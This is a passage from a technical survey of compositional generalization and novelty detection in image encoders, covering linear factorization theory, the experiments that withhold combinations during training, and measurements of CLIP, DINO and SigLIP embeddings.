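All this shows only that classifier-based detectors are not guaranteed to work. If the familiarity hypothesis is right, most airplanes will still get low logits. Some extreme failures also come from errors in the benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* describes a benchmark whose "novel" set included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911, although a gap between the oracle and ordinary detectors remained.

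The best defence of Dietterich's proposal is that it relies on an encoder trained on diverse images, not on a classifier trained only on the known classes. Li and colleagues accept that such training "softens the misspecification" when it includes examples similar to the novel ones. They set a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of known ImageNet images and counted how many images of other ImageNet categories also passed. With max logit, 85 per cent passed for ResNet-18, a small classifier, and 45 per cent for the largest DINOv2 model. By their oracle's measure, the encoder still contributed an error of more than 5 percentage points, and the best detector did clearly worse than the oracle. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a newer benchmark, every supervised model and detector tested also accepted most of the novel images at this threshold.

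The position paper therefore supports Dietterich's view that broader training improves representations and gives good reasons to doubt that existing detectors will make full use of them.

### Linear factorization

For new combinations of familiar things, theory offers something more positive. An encoder has linear factorization if the embedding of every combination is the sum of one vector for each of its concepts:

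z(c₁, …, cₖ) = u₁(c₁) + … + uₖ(cₖ)

A concept here is something like "animal" or "background", and its values are particular animals or backgrounds. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) takes this definition from earlier work by Trager and colleagues. With 60 animals and 60 backgrounds, 120 vectors can describe all 3,600 combinations.

The embedding of an unseen combination then follows from those of seen ones. For a penguin in a desert,

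z(penguin, desert) = z(penguin, beach) + z(camel, desert) − z(camel, beach)

because the camel and beach vectors cancel.

However, this embedding may not be unique. Suppose that replacing a penguin with a camel moves the embedding by the same vector as replacing a beach with a desert. Then a penguin in a desert and a camel on a beach get the same embedding, because both differ from a penguin on a beach by that vector. Linear factorization prevents different combinations from sharing an embedding only if the vectors for different concepts point in sufficiently different directions.

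### Two combinations per value can be enough

Uselis and colleagues proved that if an encoder is linearly factorized, observing two combinations per concept value can be enough to build a linear classifier that correctly identifies both concepts in every unseen combination. With 60 animals and 60 backgrounds, this requires 120 of the 3,600 combinations, or about 3 per cent.

Their proof arranges the observed combinations in a chain. Animal 1 appears with backgrounds 1 and 2, animal 2 with backgrounds 2 and 3, and so on, until the last animal appears with the last background and background 1. Subtracting the two embeddings for animal 1 leaves the difference between backgrounds 1 and 2. Subtracting the two for background 2 leaves the difference between animals 1 and 2. Continuing along the chain gives the difference between any two animals or backgrounds, which is enough to calculate the embedding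 of any unseen combination. A linear classifier can then use each concept's directions.

The result rests on several assumptions:

- The factorization must be exact, and it must hold for the unseen combinations as well as the seen ones.
- The concept vectors must jointly span 2n − 1 dimensions, where n is the number of values per concept. The proof uses this to keep the effects of the two concepts apart, which rules out coincidences like the camel on the beach. For 60 values it requires an embedding of at least 119 numbers.
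- Every observed combination must have the same number of images, and anything else that varies, such as position or lighting, must vary evenly within each.

Whether two combinations per value are enough also depends on which combinations they are. For example, with four animals and four backgrounds, animals 1 and 2 might appear only with backgrounds 1 and 2, and animals 3 and 4 only with backgrounds 3 and 4. Each value still has two combinations, but no chain of combinations connects the two blocks, so the embeddings are not enough to determine how animal 1 differs from animal 3.

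The published proof also contains a small error in treating the 2n equations for the concept vectors as independent. Only 2n − 1 of them are, because adding any vector to all the animal vectors and subtracting it from all the background vectors leaves every sum unchanged. The conclusion still holds because the proof also centres each concept's vectors so that they add up to zero, which supplies the missing condition.

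The biggest limitation is that the proposition assumes the encoder is already factorized. It covers how little data a classifier needs on top of such an encoder, but not the data needed to train the encoder. In the same paper's training runs, strong factorization appeared only when the training data covered most of the possible combinations.

### What generalization requires of an encoder

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) ask the converse question of what a model's embeddings must look like if the model handles unseen combinations correctly. They keep the encoder fixed, train a linear readout for each concept on various permitted sets of combinations, and then impose three requirements.

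- Divisibility: for every combination, there is some region of the embedding space where the readouts name exactly that combination.
- Transferability: whichever permitted set the readouts learn from, they name the concepts correctly in all combinations, seen and unseen.
- Stability: readouts from different permitted sets assign the same probabilities to each image.

Transferability already implies divisibility. Uselis and colleagues list divisibility separately because it depends only on whether the space has enough room.

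They proved that when each concept has two values, such as present and absent, an encoder that meets these requirements must be linearly factorized. The concepts must also be orthogonal, meaning that switching one concept changes the embedding at right angles to the change from switching any other. The theorem covers readouts that learn by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, and two kinds of permitted set. The first is any set with one more than half of the 2ᵏ combinations, which is just enough to guarantee that both values of every concept appear. The second has only k + 1 combinations: an anchor and k variants that each differ from it in one concept. For ten concepts, these sets contain 513 and 11 of the 1,024 combinations.

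The proof relies on a known property of gradient descent. If a flat boundary can separate two groups of points, training on the cross-entropy loss gradually turns the readout towards the boundary with the widest margin, which lies midway between the closest parts of the two groups. In a set built around an anchor, only one combination has the switched value of a given concept, so it must lie on the edge of the margin. Stability requires the boundary to stay the same when the anchor changes. Since every combination is the only one with the switched value for some choice of anchor, every combination must lie on the edge of the margin. With suitable scaling, the logit for a concept is +1 whenever the concept is present and −1 whenever it is absent, regardless of what else is in the image.

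The widest-margin boundary is perpendicular to the shortest line between the odd combination and the rest of the set. Uselis and colleagues show that this line ends at the anchor, which differs from the odd combination only in the concept at issue. Switching that concept therefore always shifts the embedding by the same vector, which gives linear factorization. This vector is parallel to the concept's readout direction. Switching any other concept leaves the logit unchanged, so the other concept's shift must be perpendicular to the first concept's readout direction.

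Even when each concept adds a fixed vector to the embedding, a readout can fail on an unseen combination if those vectors are not perpendicular. Suppose an image with neither of two concepts, A and B, has the embedding (0, 0). Adding A shifts it by (1, 0), and adding B shifts it by (1, 1), so the four combinations are at (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1). If we leave out "B alone" and train a readout for A on the other three, the widest-margin boundary is the vertical line x = 0.5. The readout then wrongly classifies "B alone", at (1, 1), as containing A. If B instead shifts the embedding by (0, 1), "B alone" is at (0, 1) and the readout classifies it correctly.

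In this two-value setting, linear factorization with orthogonal concepts is both necessary and sufficient for transferability and stability.

The theorem is narrower than "requires" in the title suggests. The requirements must hold for every permitted training set, and Uselis and colleagues describe stability as an idealization. They also retrain only the readout, whereas developers train a real encoder once, on one dataset. A model that names most unseen combinations correctly may therefore fall well short of the ideal geometry. Uselis and colleagues found only partial factorization in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO.

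A list of concepts also leaves out how things are arranged. A person on a cat and a cat on a person both contain a person and a cat. If those were the only two concepts in the sum, both scenes would have the same embedding, so even a perfectly factorized encoder could give a novel arrangement the same embedding as a familiar one. The theorem also doesn't cover novel categories, because it takes the list of possible values as given, and an encoder that never learned about trunks, for example, has no trunk vector to add.

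### How many dimensions combinations need

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the embedding dimension needed to represent them. Uselis and colleagues proved that if linear readouts correctly identify every concept's value in all nᵏ combinations of k concepts with n values each, the embedding dimension d must satisfy d ≥ k, regardless of n.

For example, three yes-or-no concepts have eight combinations, and each concept's readout divides the embedding space with one flat boundary. In a plane, three straight lines create at most seven regions, so at least one combination has no region of its own. In three dimensions, three planes can create all eight regions.

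A single dimension can hold any number of values that a readout can distinguish. Suppose an encoder places value j at the point j on a line, and the readout gives that value the logit 2jx − j² at position x. This equals x² − (x − j)², so the value closest to x always gets the highest logit, however many values there are.

Such tight packing is bad for detecting novel categories, though. A new animal somewhere along the line would get the name of its nearest neighbour, and the embedding would have no spare direction to set it apart.

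If each logit may take only two values, one when its concept value is present and another when it is absent, the bound rises to d ≥ 1 + k(n − 1). For 60 animals and 60 backgrounds, the minimum increases from 2 dimensions to 119. Frozen encoders that output several hundred numbers have more than enough dimensions for two such concepts, but photographs vary in many more than two ways.

### A worked example: represented perfectly, but not flagged

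The following example is as favourable to the encoder as possible. Two concepts have n values each. The encoder gives each value its own coordinate, which is 1 when the value is present and 0 otherwise, and adds the vectors for the two concepts. Every combination has its own embedding, the concepts are orthogonal, and a linear readout can identify the value of each concept without error. All n² combinations appear equally often in the training data except one, which never appears, and there is no noise.

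For n = 2, one coordinate per concept is enough. The seen cells are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the unseen cell is (0, 0). The average of the seen cells is (2/3, 2/3), each coordinate has a variance of 2/9, and the covariance between the two coordinates is −1/9. The squared Mahalanobis distance from the average is 2 for each seen cell and 8 for the unseen one.

For larger n, some directions never vary, because exactly one value of each concept is always present. The ordinary inverse of the covariance matrix doesn't exist, so the calculation uses a pseudo-inverse, which ignores those directions. The squared distance of the unseen cell is

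(n + 1)(2n − 1)/(n − 1) − 1

and the average for seen cells is 2n − 2. The formula comes from the theory of regression. With all n² cells present, each has a leverage (a measure of how far it stands apart from the rest) of h = (2n − 1)/n². Leaving a cell out changes its leverage to h/(1 − h), and multiplying by the n² − 1 remaining cells and subtracting 1 gives the result.

| Values per concept (n) | Squared Mahalanobis, seen (mean) | Squared Mahalanobis, unseen | Nearest-neighbour distance, seen / unseen | Max logit for each concept, seen / unseen |
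| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 / 1.41 | 1 / 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 0 / 1.41 | 1 / 1 |
| 10 | 18 | 22.2 | 0 / 1.41 | 1 / 1 |
| 60 | 118 | 122.0 | 0 / 1.41 | 1 / 1 |

Mahalanobis distance separates the unseen cell from the seen ones less clearly as the grid grows. The gap between the unseen cell and the average seen one shrinks from 6 towards 4, while the distances themselves keep increasing. Without noise, the unseen cell still ranks highest, but even slight noise can hide it. Suppose the embedding has 384 numbers, n is 10, and each number varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.01. Then 366 directions contain only noise, and Mahalanobis distance scales each of them up until it counts as much as a real difference between animals. The squared distances of ordinary images then vary by about 27, far more than the gap of 4.2, so the AUROC is about 0.54, barely better than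 guessing.

Nearest-neighbour distance easily separates the unseen combination from seen ones under the same noise. A seen image typically lies about 0.28 from a stored image of its own cell, while the unseen combination is about 1.44 from the closest cells, which differ from it in one concept. This advantage depends on low variation within cells. If the standard deviation is 0.3 instead, the two distances are about 8.3 and 8.4, too close to separate reliably. Mahalanobis distance can also work if an engineer calculates a separate average for each seen combination and scales by the variation within combinations, which requires labels for the combinations.

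The logits do not distinguish the unseen cell from the others. The highest animal logit and the highest background logit are both 1 for every cell, because the unseen cell contains an ordinary animal and an ordinary background. This holds beyond the example, since in the two-value setting of the 2026 theorem, transferability and stability require that each concept's logits not depend on the other concepts. The better a model generalizes to new combinations in this sense, the less its confidence can indicate that a combination is new.

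As with Dietterich's winged elephant, an encoder could represent a Onewheel's board, wheel and rider perfectly while a detector based on max logit missed the new combination. A detector that read off two concepts and checked whether the pair was in the training data would flag a missing pair, but on web data it would raise alarms constantly. Uselis and colleagues found that most of the adjective-noun pairs they examined never occur in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, and that plausible pairs such as "melted apple" are rare or absent.

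Many of those alarms would also be pointless, since a model that generalizes well would name the melted apple correctly. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that engineers should judge a safety monitor by whether it discards incorrect predictions, not by whether it spots unfamiliar inputs. By that standard, a monitor that doesn't flag the melted apple hasn't failed. Failing to flag an unfamiliar combination would matter if the correct response depended on the combination, as it might for a self-driving car that recognizes a board, a wheel and a person but has never had to predict how they move together.

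## Experiments that withhold combinations during training

The two-combination proposition does not establish what kind of training produces a factorized encoder. To find out, researchers train networks from scratch on images that exclude some combinations. They then know exactly which combinations the network has seen, which is rarely possible with web-scale data. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) describes the same difficulty with large language models, which may succeed on a supposedly new combination only because it was in the training set. Searching a web dataset's captions only partly solves the problem, because a photograph can show a melted apple that its caption doesn't mention.

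### Two concepts on a grid

Uselis and colleagues (2025) used two concepts with n values each, such as ten digits and ten colours, giving n² combinations. Each value appears in exactly k combinations during training. The first digit appears with colours 1 to k, the second with colours 2 to k + 1, and so on, wrapping around at the end. Combination coverage, the share of possible combinations that appear in training, is therefore k/n. With n = 10 and k = 4, the network trains on 40 combinations and is tested on the other 60. Other properties, such as position or background, vary without labels.

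The network was a ResNet-50 with random starting weights and two output layers on a shared encoder, one for each concept. The main experiments used five sets of images:

- dSprites, with hearts of different sizes and orientations
- Shapes3D, with simple solids in a coloured room
- Coloured MNIST, with handwritten digits in different colours
- PUG, with computer-generated animals against different backgrounds
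- FSprites, with irregular outlines that the researchers made by joining 5 to 15 points.

From each training run, Uselis and colleagues kept the version of the network that scored best on the test combinations, an advantage that an engineer would not have. The accuracies are therefore optimistic, which makes the failures more convincing.

With three values per concept and two combinations per value, the networks identified the concepts in seen combinations almost perfectly. On unseen combinations, accuracy for MNIST digits fell to roughly 22 per cent, below the 33 per cent expected from guessing among three digits.

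The layout of the grid suggests why. Suppose the digit 0 appears in red and green, 1 in green and blue, and 2 in blue and red. A blue digit in training is always a 1 or a 2, so a network can learn to treat blue as evidence against 0. This shortcut works in training but gives the wrong answer for a blue 0. Accuracy fell much less for other concepts, by 3 per cent for orientation in FSprites and 17 per cent for object colour in Shapes3D.

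### More images or more combinations?

Uselis and colleagues then gave the networks up to four times as many images of the same combinations. Accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60 to 80 per cent below accuracy on seen ones.

This test was harsher than necessary because each digit and each colour appeared in only one combination. If every 0 is red and every 1 is green, the digit labels and the colour labels carry the same information, and nothing in the data indicates which label refers to the shape, however many images there are. Both output layers can therefore use colour alone. For a green 0, they would output "green" and "1", getting the digit wrong.

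The paper's appendix reports a fairer version of the test on MPI3D, a set of photographs of real objects on a robotic arm. Each of three values appeared in two combinations, so the data did distinguish the concepts. Extra photographs still didn't help, but more combinations did.

The clearest comparison holds the number of images constant. The table also includes vision transformers, which Uselis and colleagues trained to check that the results did not depend on the ResNet.

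| Dataset and network | Combinations per value | Training images | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coloured MNIST, ResNet-50 | 4 of 10 | 60,000 | 66.0% |
| Coloured MNIST, ResNet-50 | 8 of 10 | 60,000 | 95.1% |
| Coloured MNIST, transformer | 4 of 10 | 60,000 | 71.0% |
| Coloured MNIST, transformer | 8 of 10 | 60,000 | 94.5% |
| FSprites, ResNet-50 | 13 of 14 | 60,000 | 80.1% |
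| FSprites, transformer | 13 of 14 | 60,000 | 66.0% |
| FSprites, transformer | 13 of 14 | 120,000 | 57.3% |

On Coloured MNIST, the ResNet's accuracy rose by 29 points when the number of combinations doubled, even though there were half as many images of each one. This separates the variety of the training data from its quantity, which had changed together in the CIFAR-100 experiment with 80 extra classes. The FSprites rows show that high coverage doesn't guarantee success when the shapes are hard to tell apart.

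These figures average accuracy over the two concepts, which can hide a large difference between them. For instance, if the ResNet with 4 of 10 combinations classified every colour correctly, it must have classified only about a third of the digits correctly.

Adding more values per concept also helped, even when the number of combinations per value stayed the same, which lowers the share of all combinations seen in training. With two combinations per value, that share is 67 per cent for three values and 20 per cent for ten. So the share cannot be all that matters, and the number of different values and combinations seems to matter too.

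### Three phases

Uselis and colleagues investigated why networks fail by measuring three properties of the networks' embeddings. They used a balanced set of images with 100 examples of every combination, including the unseen ones.

- Decodability is the accuracy of new linear probes. The probes train on embeddings from all combinations and then name the concepts in further images.
- Linearity is how well a sum of concept vectors predicts each embedding. If z(x) is the embedding of image x, ẑ(x) is the sum for its two concept values, and z̄ is the average embedding, then R² = 1 − Σₓ‖z(x) − ẑ(x)‖² / Σₓ‖z(x) − z̄‖². A value of 1 means the sums predict every embedding exactly.
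- Orthogonality is the average cosine of the angle between a vector for one concept and a vector for the other. Vectors at right angles have a cosine of 0.

The last measure can miss overlap between concepts because the published formula lets positive and negative cosines cancel. For example, suppose two concepts each have two values, with the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The four cosines between the concepts are 1, −1, −1 and 1, which average 0 even though both concepts lie along the same line.

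As coverage increased, the networks went through three phases.

| Coverage | Probe accuracy on all combinations | Network's accuracy on unseen combinations | Geometry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below about 10% | Below 80% | Chance | Concepts entangled |
| About 25% to 75% | About 100% | 60% to 80% | Linearity and orthogonality begin to appear |
| Above about 75% | About 100% | Above 90% on most datasets | R² above 0.8, average cosine near 0 |

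In the first phase, the failure comes from the encoder. Its features are spurious, meaning that they follow accidental patterns in the training data instead of the concepts. Even a linear probe trained on labelled examples of every combination often gets the concepts wrong, so different combinations probably have overlapping embeddings. No detector can undo this overlap, called aliasing, although a more flexible probe might have found information that the linear one missed.

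The second phase is the most informative about novelty. At 25 per cent coverage, three quarters of the combinations in the balanced set were absent from training, yet the probes named the concepts almost perfectly. A probe can name both concepts in every image only if different combinations have different embeddings, so the unseen combinations already had distinct embeddings, though the network still misnamed many of them.

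Those errors have two possible causes. The embedding may be misplaced, so that it does not lie at the sum of its concept vectors. For example, blue might shift a 0 in a different direction from a 1 or a 2, so that a blue 0 ends up on the wrong side of the boundary. Or the embedding may lie exactly at the sum, but the readout has learned a boundary that works only for the seen combinations. Retraining the readout on all combinations could fix either problem, so high decodability does not show which one caused the errors. R² can help because, of the two, only misplacement lowers it. R² was still rising in the second phase, so misplacement probably caused many of the errors. However, Uselis and colleagues averaged R² over all combinations and did not report it for the unseen ones alone.

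That averaging also matters in the third phase, because at 90 per cent coverage nine tenths of the combinations used to calculate R² come from training. R² could therefore be high even if the unseen combinations were misplaced. The networks' own readouts provide better evidence, because they usually classified the unseen combinations correctly without having trained on them.

Uselis and colleagues measured accuracy but did not compute a novelty score, so their results do not show whether a detector would flag any of these combinations. The probes, like Garrepalli's oracle, had labelled examples that a detector would lack. Nearest-neighbour distance might still flag the unseen combinations if position and background don't change the embeddings too much. The researchers released their code and data, so this would be fairly easy to test.

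The networks also had labels for both concepts, which rewarded the encoder for keeping information about both, whereas nothing rewarded the cat-and-dog classifier for keeping a trunk feature. The second phase is therefore good evidence that an encoder can give new combinations of labelled concepts their own embeddings, but it provides little evidence about unlabelled features.

### Earlier experiments

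*When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020) partly anticipated the finding that variety matters more than quantity. Madan, Henry and colleagues trained convolutional networks, the usual image classifiers of the time, to name both an object and the angle of view. They asked, for example, whether a network that had seen a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side could recognize a Thunderbird from the side. Their images included computer-generated street scenes with five car models and photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable.

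Madan and colleagues set aside a fixed group of test combinations before training on more and more of the others. This gives their design an advantage over the later experiments of Uselis and colleagues, where each combination added to training is removed from the test set, so networks at different levels of coverage are tested on different combinations.

With the number of images held constant, training on more combinations made the networks much more accurate on unseen combinations and somewhat less accurate on seen ones. The improvement might have occurred only because the extra training views were closer to the test views. To check, Madan and colleagues added the closest views first and increasingly distant ones later, and accuracy on unseen combinations kept rising.

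They also compared a shared network for both tasks with two separate networks. The shared network did as well or slightly better on seen combinations, but the separate ones were far better on unseen combinations, even with an eighth as many neurons. In the networks that generalized well, some neurons responded to one car model from any angle, and others responded to one angle for any car model.

This specialization makes it harder to detect novel combinations. If the category network ignores the angle completely, it gives a Thunderbird the same embedding from the side as from the front. That helps with naming the car, but it aliases the two combinations of car and angle. A detector would have to check the pairing across both networks.

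*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) tested 17 training methods and more than 2,000 models, using about 30 per cent of the available images for training. The models had to estimate properties such as size, colour and position. In one test, a model might train on small hearts and large squares and then be tested on large hearts and small squares. Performance generally dropped whatever the method, most sharply on photographs of real objects, although the models did quite well with new combinations on some simpler images.

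Some evidence suggests that the encoder is the cause. When Schott and colleagues trained a readout on the same limited data but gave it an ideal embedding, with a separate number for each property, it generalized almost perfectly.

They also tested values outside the training range, such as objects larger than any in training. The models tended to give answers closer to the training average than the true value was, so they judged a very large object to be an ordinary large one. Different models also made similar errors, which is a problem for detectors that treat disagreement between networks as a sign of novelty. When only one property was out of range, the models usually still estimated the others correctly.

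### How much coverage is enough?

Later work supports the general finding but not a universal threshold of 75 per cent. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained image generators on the same kind of grid in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* They withheld up to eight of the ten diagonals in a ten-by-ten grid while keeping the total number of images similar. The generators' ability to draw unseen combinations collapsed as more diagonals were withheld. New colour pairings were the easiest to draw, new pairings of colour and number were harder, and new pairings of colour and spatial arrangement were the hardest. This is a partial replication because the two teams overlap and because a generator may fail to draw a scene that an encoder would represent distinctly.

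*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) reports that scaling up data and model size was enough to produce compositional generalization. The added data consisted of more distinct tasks, not more examples of the same ones, so the result agrees with Uselis and colleagues' finding about variety. The tasks were abstract mathematical functions assembled from reusable modules, not images.

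The two studies differ on coverage. Redhardt and colleagues withheld as much as 99.9 per cent of the tasks in their largest experiments, and generalization improved as the number of tasks grew. The number of training tasks the networks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks, so the required share shrank. The choice of training tasks also mattered, because generalization requires that no group of modules appear only with each other. The two-combination proposition fails in a similar way when animals and backgrounds form disconnected blocks.

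*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) also reports success with much less than 75 per cent coverage. Performance levelled off once training included about 8 of 16 possible tasks for shorter sequences and 16 of 64 for longer ones, provided that the training tasks covered the pairs of steps well. The coverage needed can also depend on the type of encoder. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) reports that object-centric encoders, which represent each object separately, did better than ordinary encoders on the harder unseen combinations and were generally preferable when training data were limited or lacked variety.

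This matters for foundation models because web data contain a very large number of combinations but only a tiny share of those possible. The results with more values, and those of Redhardt and colleagues, suggest that the number of combinations and the links between them may matter more than the share. If the share decided the outcome, these models would stay in the first phase.

The experiment closest to a real foundation model shows that extra combinations can also hurt performance. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models from scratch on roughly half a million to ten million images. They controlled which kinds of object appeared in which styles, such as photographs, paintings and sketches. Except in the last row, the table shows accuracy on sketches of objects that the models had seen only in other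 styles.

| Training images | Accuracy on the test sketches |
| --- | --- |
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other objects on the answer list | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of objects not on the answer list | 36.9% |
| All styles, including sketches of the tested objects | 44.3% |

Training on a variety of styles helped considerably, but adding sketches of some objects on the answer list slightly lowered accuracy on the rest. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model learns to assume a sketch always shows one of the objects it has seen sketched, much as a network might learn that blue makes a 0 less likely. Accuracy rose when they replaced those sketches with sketches of objects not on the list. This supports their explanation, but the model may still have learned the shortcut, since the objects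 it would wrongly favour were no longer possible answers.

Quick doodles were a more extreme case. A model trained on all the styles named 50.7 per cent of doodles correctly when it had seen doodles of the same kind of object, but only 1.7 per cent when it had not. The doodles' embeddings also clustered apart from those of other images. When Kempf and colleagues removed every mention of style from the captions, the two groups of embeddings moved closer together, but accuracy on kinds of object the model had not seen as doodles fell to 0.7 per cent. Inside the network, doodles still shared fewer features with the other styles.

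## Measurements of pretrained encoders on unusual combinations

The CLIP models that Kempf and colleagues trained saw at most about ten million images. LAION-400M has 40 times as many, but that is still few compared with the number of possible combinations. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, counted 21,718 words that appear more than 10,000 times in LAION-400M's captions, leaving out words like "the". Those words can form about 236 million pairs and 1.7 trillion groups of three. Many of these would be nonsense, but some sensible pairs are rare or missing too. Besides "melted apple", Uselis and colleagues (2025) give the example "tiny seat".

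The experiments on small networks did not show whether such sparse coverage prevents an encoder from separating new combinations. Several groups have since measured the pretrained encoders directly.

### Recovering concept vectors from two combinations

Uselis and colleagues tested four frozen encoders: a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels, a ResNet-50 trained with the first version of DINO, DINOv2, and CLIP. They used only two combinations per concept value and followed their proof to recover one vector for each value. They labeled each image of an unseen combination by projecting its embedding onto these vectors and reading off a value for each concept. This method would make no errors if the encoder were perfectly factorized and met the proof's other assumptions.

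On the computer-generated animals in PUG, all four encoders identified the background in more than 90 per cent of unseen combinations. On every set of images, the best encoder passed 90 per cent on at least one concept. CLIP did best on colour and on tasks that combine colours with digits, while DINOv2 did best on size, shape, orientation and animal type. A plausible reason is that the captions used to train CLIP often mention colour, whereas DINO's training teaches the encoder to give differently coloured versions of the same photograph similar embeddings.

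No encoder came close to perfect accuracy on everything. This matters because an encoder must represent both concepts in an unusual combination. If it captures the desert but not the penguin, it may place the image among familiar pictures of other animals in deserts. But a low score does not always mean that representations overlap. For example, the vectors for many orientations might lie close to one plane, which breaks an assumption of the proof even if each orientation has a distinct position in that plane.

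Uselis and colleagues also trained ordinary probes, including small neural networks, on the seen combinations and tested them on the rest. All the pretrained encoders did better than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, and CLIP and DINOv2 did best. Results for every pretrained encoder kept improving as the probes were trained on more combinations, so pretraining reduced the need for varied examples but did not remove it.

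### How far the embeddings factorize

In their 2026 paper, Uselis and colleagues measured factorization in a much larger group of encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, including DINOv3. They used PUG, dSprites and MPI3D, and calculated the same R² as in the training experiments, but first kept only the directions in the embedding that linear probes use to predict the listed concepts. They then rescaled the embeddings to vary equally along those directions, so that a few dominant ones could not inflate the result.

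The pretrained encoders scored between 0.4 and 0.6, so adding up one vector per concept accounts for roughly half of the relevant variation. An encoder with random weights scored between 0.12 and 0.42. The ranges overlap slightly, but every pretrained encoder scored higher than the random one on the same images. Scores were similar across the model families, so training with captions does not seem essential for this structure.

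The vectors for different concepts were close to perpendicular. The average cosine between them was 0.09 to 0.12 (an angle of about 84 degrees), compared with 0.32 for the random encoder. Within a single concept, the average cosine was 0.53 to 0.55. Concepts that vary along a scale, such as size or position, usually took up no more than four dimensions and often only two.

To test whether factorization is correlated with better generalization, Uselis and colleagues trained linear probes on 10 per cent of the combinations and tested them on another 10 per cent. Encoders with a higher R² were more accurate on the unseen combinations in all three sets of images. The trend persisted when the share used for training ranged from 0.1 to 99.9 per cent. The random encoder had the same kind of architecture as one of the CLIP models but had low R² and low accuracy, so embedding size cannot explain the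 correlation. Better training might still improve both factorization and accuracy without one causing the other.

*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) reports a similar relationship in encoders trained further on images where each shape appeared in only two colours. Encoders that kept shape and colour in more clearly separate parts of the embedding tended to perform better.

An R² of 0.5 is hard to interpret as evidence about aliasing, because the half of the variance that the sum doesn't explain could be error that moves an unusual combination towards a familiar one, or information specific to that combination, which would make its embedding more distinct. The "unseen" combinations were also new only to the probe, and may have been in the encoder's training data.

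### Combinations missing from the pretraining data

Abbasi, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2024), in *Deciphering the Role of Representation Disentanglement*, made an early attempt to find combinations that were new to the encoder itself. They paired 1,000 ImageNet objects with 140 adjectives and generated images of all 140,000 combinations with a text-to-image model. Human evaluators discarded any image that didn't clearly show both the object and the attribute. They then searched the captions of several large public datasets, including LAION, and dropped every pair whose two words appeared in the same caption, even if the words were unrelated there. Finally, they removed images that closely resembled one in those datasets. About 21,000 combinations remained.

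CLIP models had to pick the right caption for each image from roughly 21,000. The table gives their accuracy and two measures of how well each model separates properties. For the first, Abbasi and colleagues found the 100 numbers in the embedding most informative about each property of simple 3D scenes, then counted how many were shared across properties. For the second, they took two images that differed only in the colour of an object and swapped numbers between the embeddings until the model matched the caption with the new colour.

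| Training data and encoder | Accuracy on unusual pairs | Shared numbers | Swaps needed to change colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAION, large transformer | 64.6% | 2 | 40 |
| LAION, smaller transformer | 61.1% | 7 | 90 |
| OpenAI, large transformer | 52.3% | 3 | 5 |
| OpenAI, smaller transformer | 47.1% | 6 | 30 |
| Conceptual Captions, ResNet-50 | 26.6% | 15 | 200 |
| YFCC, ResNet-50 | 12.2% | 21 | 250 |

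Guessing would give about 0.005 per cent, so an accuracy of 64.6 per cent is good evidence that the embeddings contain information about both parts of most of these pairs. However, the captions listed only unusual pairs, about 21 per object on average, so the test doesn't show how far a strange version of an object lies from an ordinary one, which a detector would need. The test also covers only combinations that an image generator could draw convincingly. OpenAI's training data are private, so nobody could check that the pairs were new to its models.

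Abbasi and colleagues concluded that more accurate models separate properties better and need fewer swaps. This holds within each training set but not always across them, as OpenAI's large model needed 5 swaps while the more accurate LAION model needed 40. The quantity of data didn't explain accuracy, since a model trained on a filtered version of one web collection was more accurate than a model trained on the unfiltered version, which had seven billion more images.

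Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, used real photographs instead. They took standard test sets of captioned photographs and selected the examples whose objects had each appeared in a model's pretraining data but never all together. In the task of finding the photograph that matched a caption, 17 to 44 per cent of test examples met this condition, depending on the pretraining data.

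The CLIP models put the right photograph among their top ten almost as often for new combinations as for familiar ones. Success also rose steadily with the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies in the pretraining data,

f_avg = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n)

where fᵢ is the number of training examples that contain object i. If one object appears a million times and another 100 times, the geometric mean is 10,000, while the ordinary average is about 500,000. The rare object therefore has a large effect, and Wiedemer and colleagues concluded that rare objects are the bottleneck for understanding new combinations.

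Their definition of "new" is fairly loose. A photograph with five objects qualifies if the five never appeared together in training, even if every pair among them is common. An object counted as present in a training example only if the caption mentioned it and an automatic tagger found it in the image, so some supposedly new combinations had probably appeared in images with incomplete captions. The task also may not require the model to represent combinations, since a search engine could find a dog with an umbrella by looking for pictures with a dog and keeping those that also have an umbrella.

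Qu and Xie found that the combination does affect how well CLIP recognizes the parts. For each pair of words in LAION-400M's captions, they calculated the pointwise mutual information,

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

which is zero if the words occur together as often as chance would predict and negative if they occur together less often. This separates rare pairings from rare words. They then generated images that paired an ImageNet object with some other item and asked CLIP to name the ImageNet object. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest PMI than for the 5 per cent with the highest. Across the whole range, PMI and average accuracy had a correlation of 0.97.

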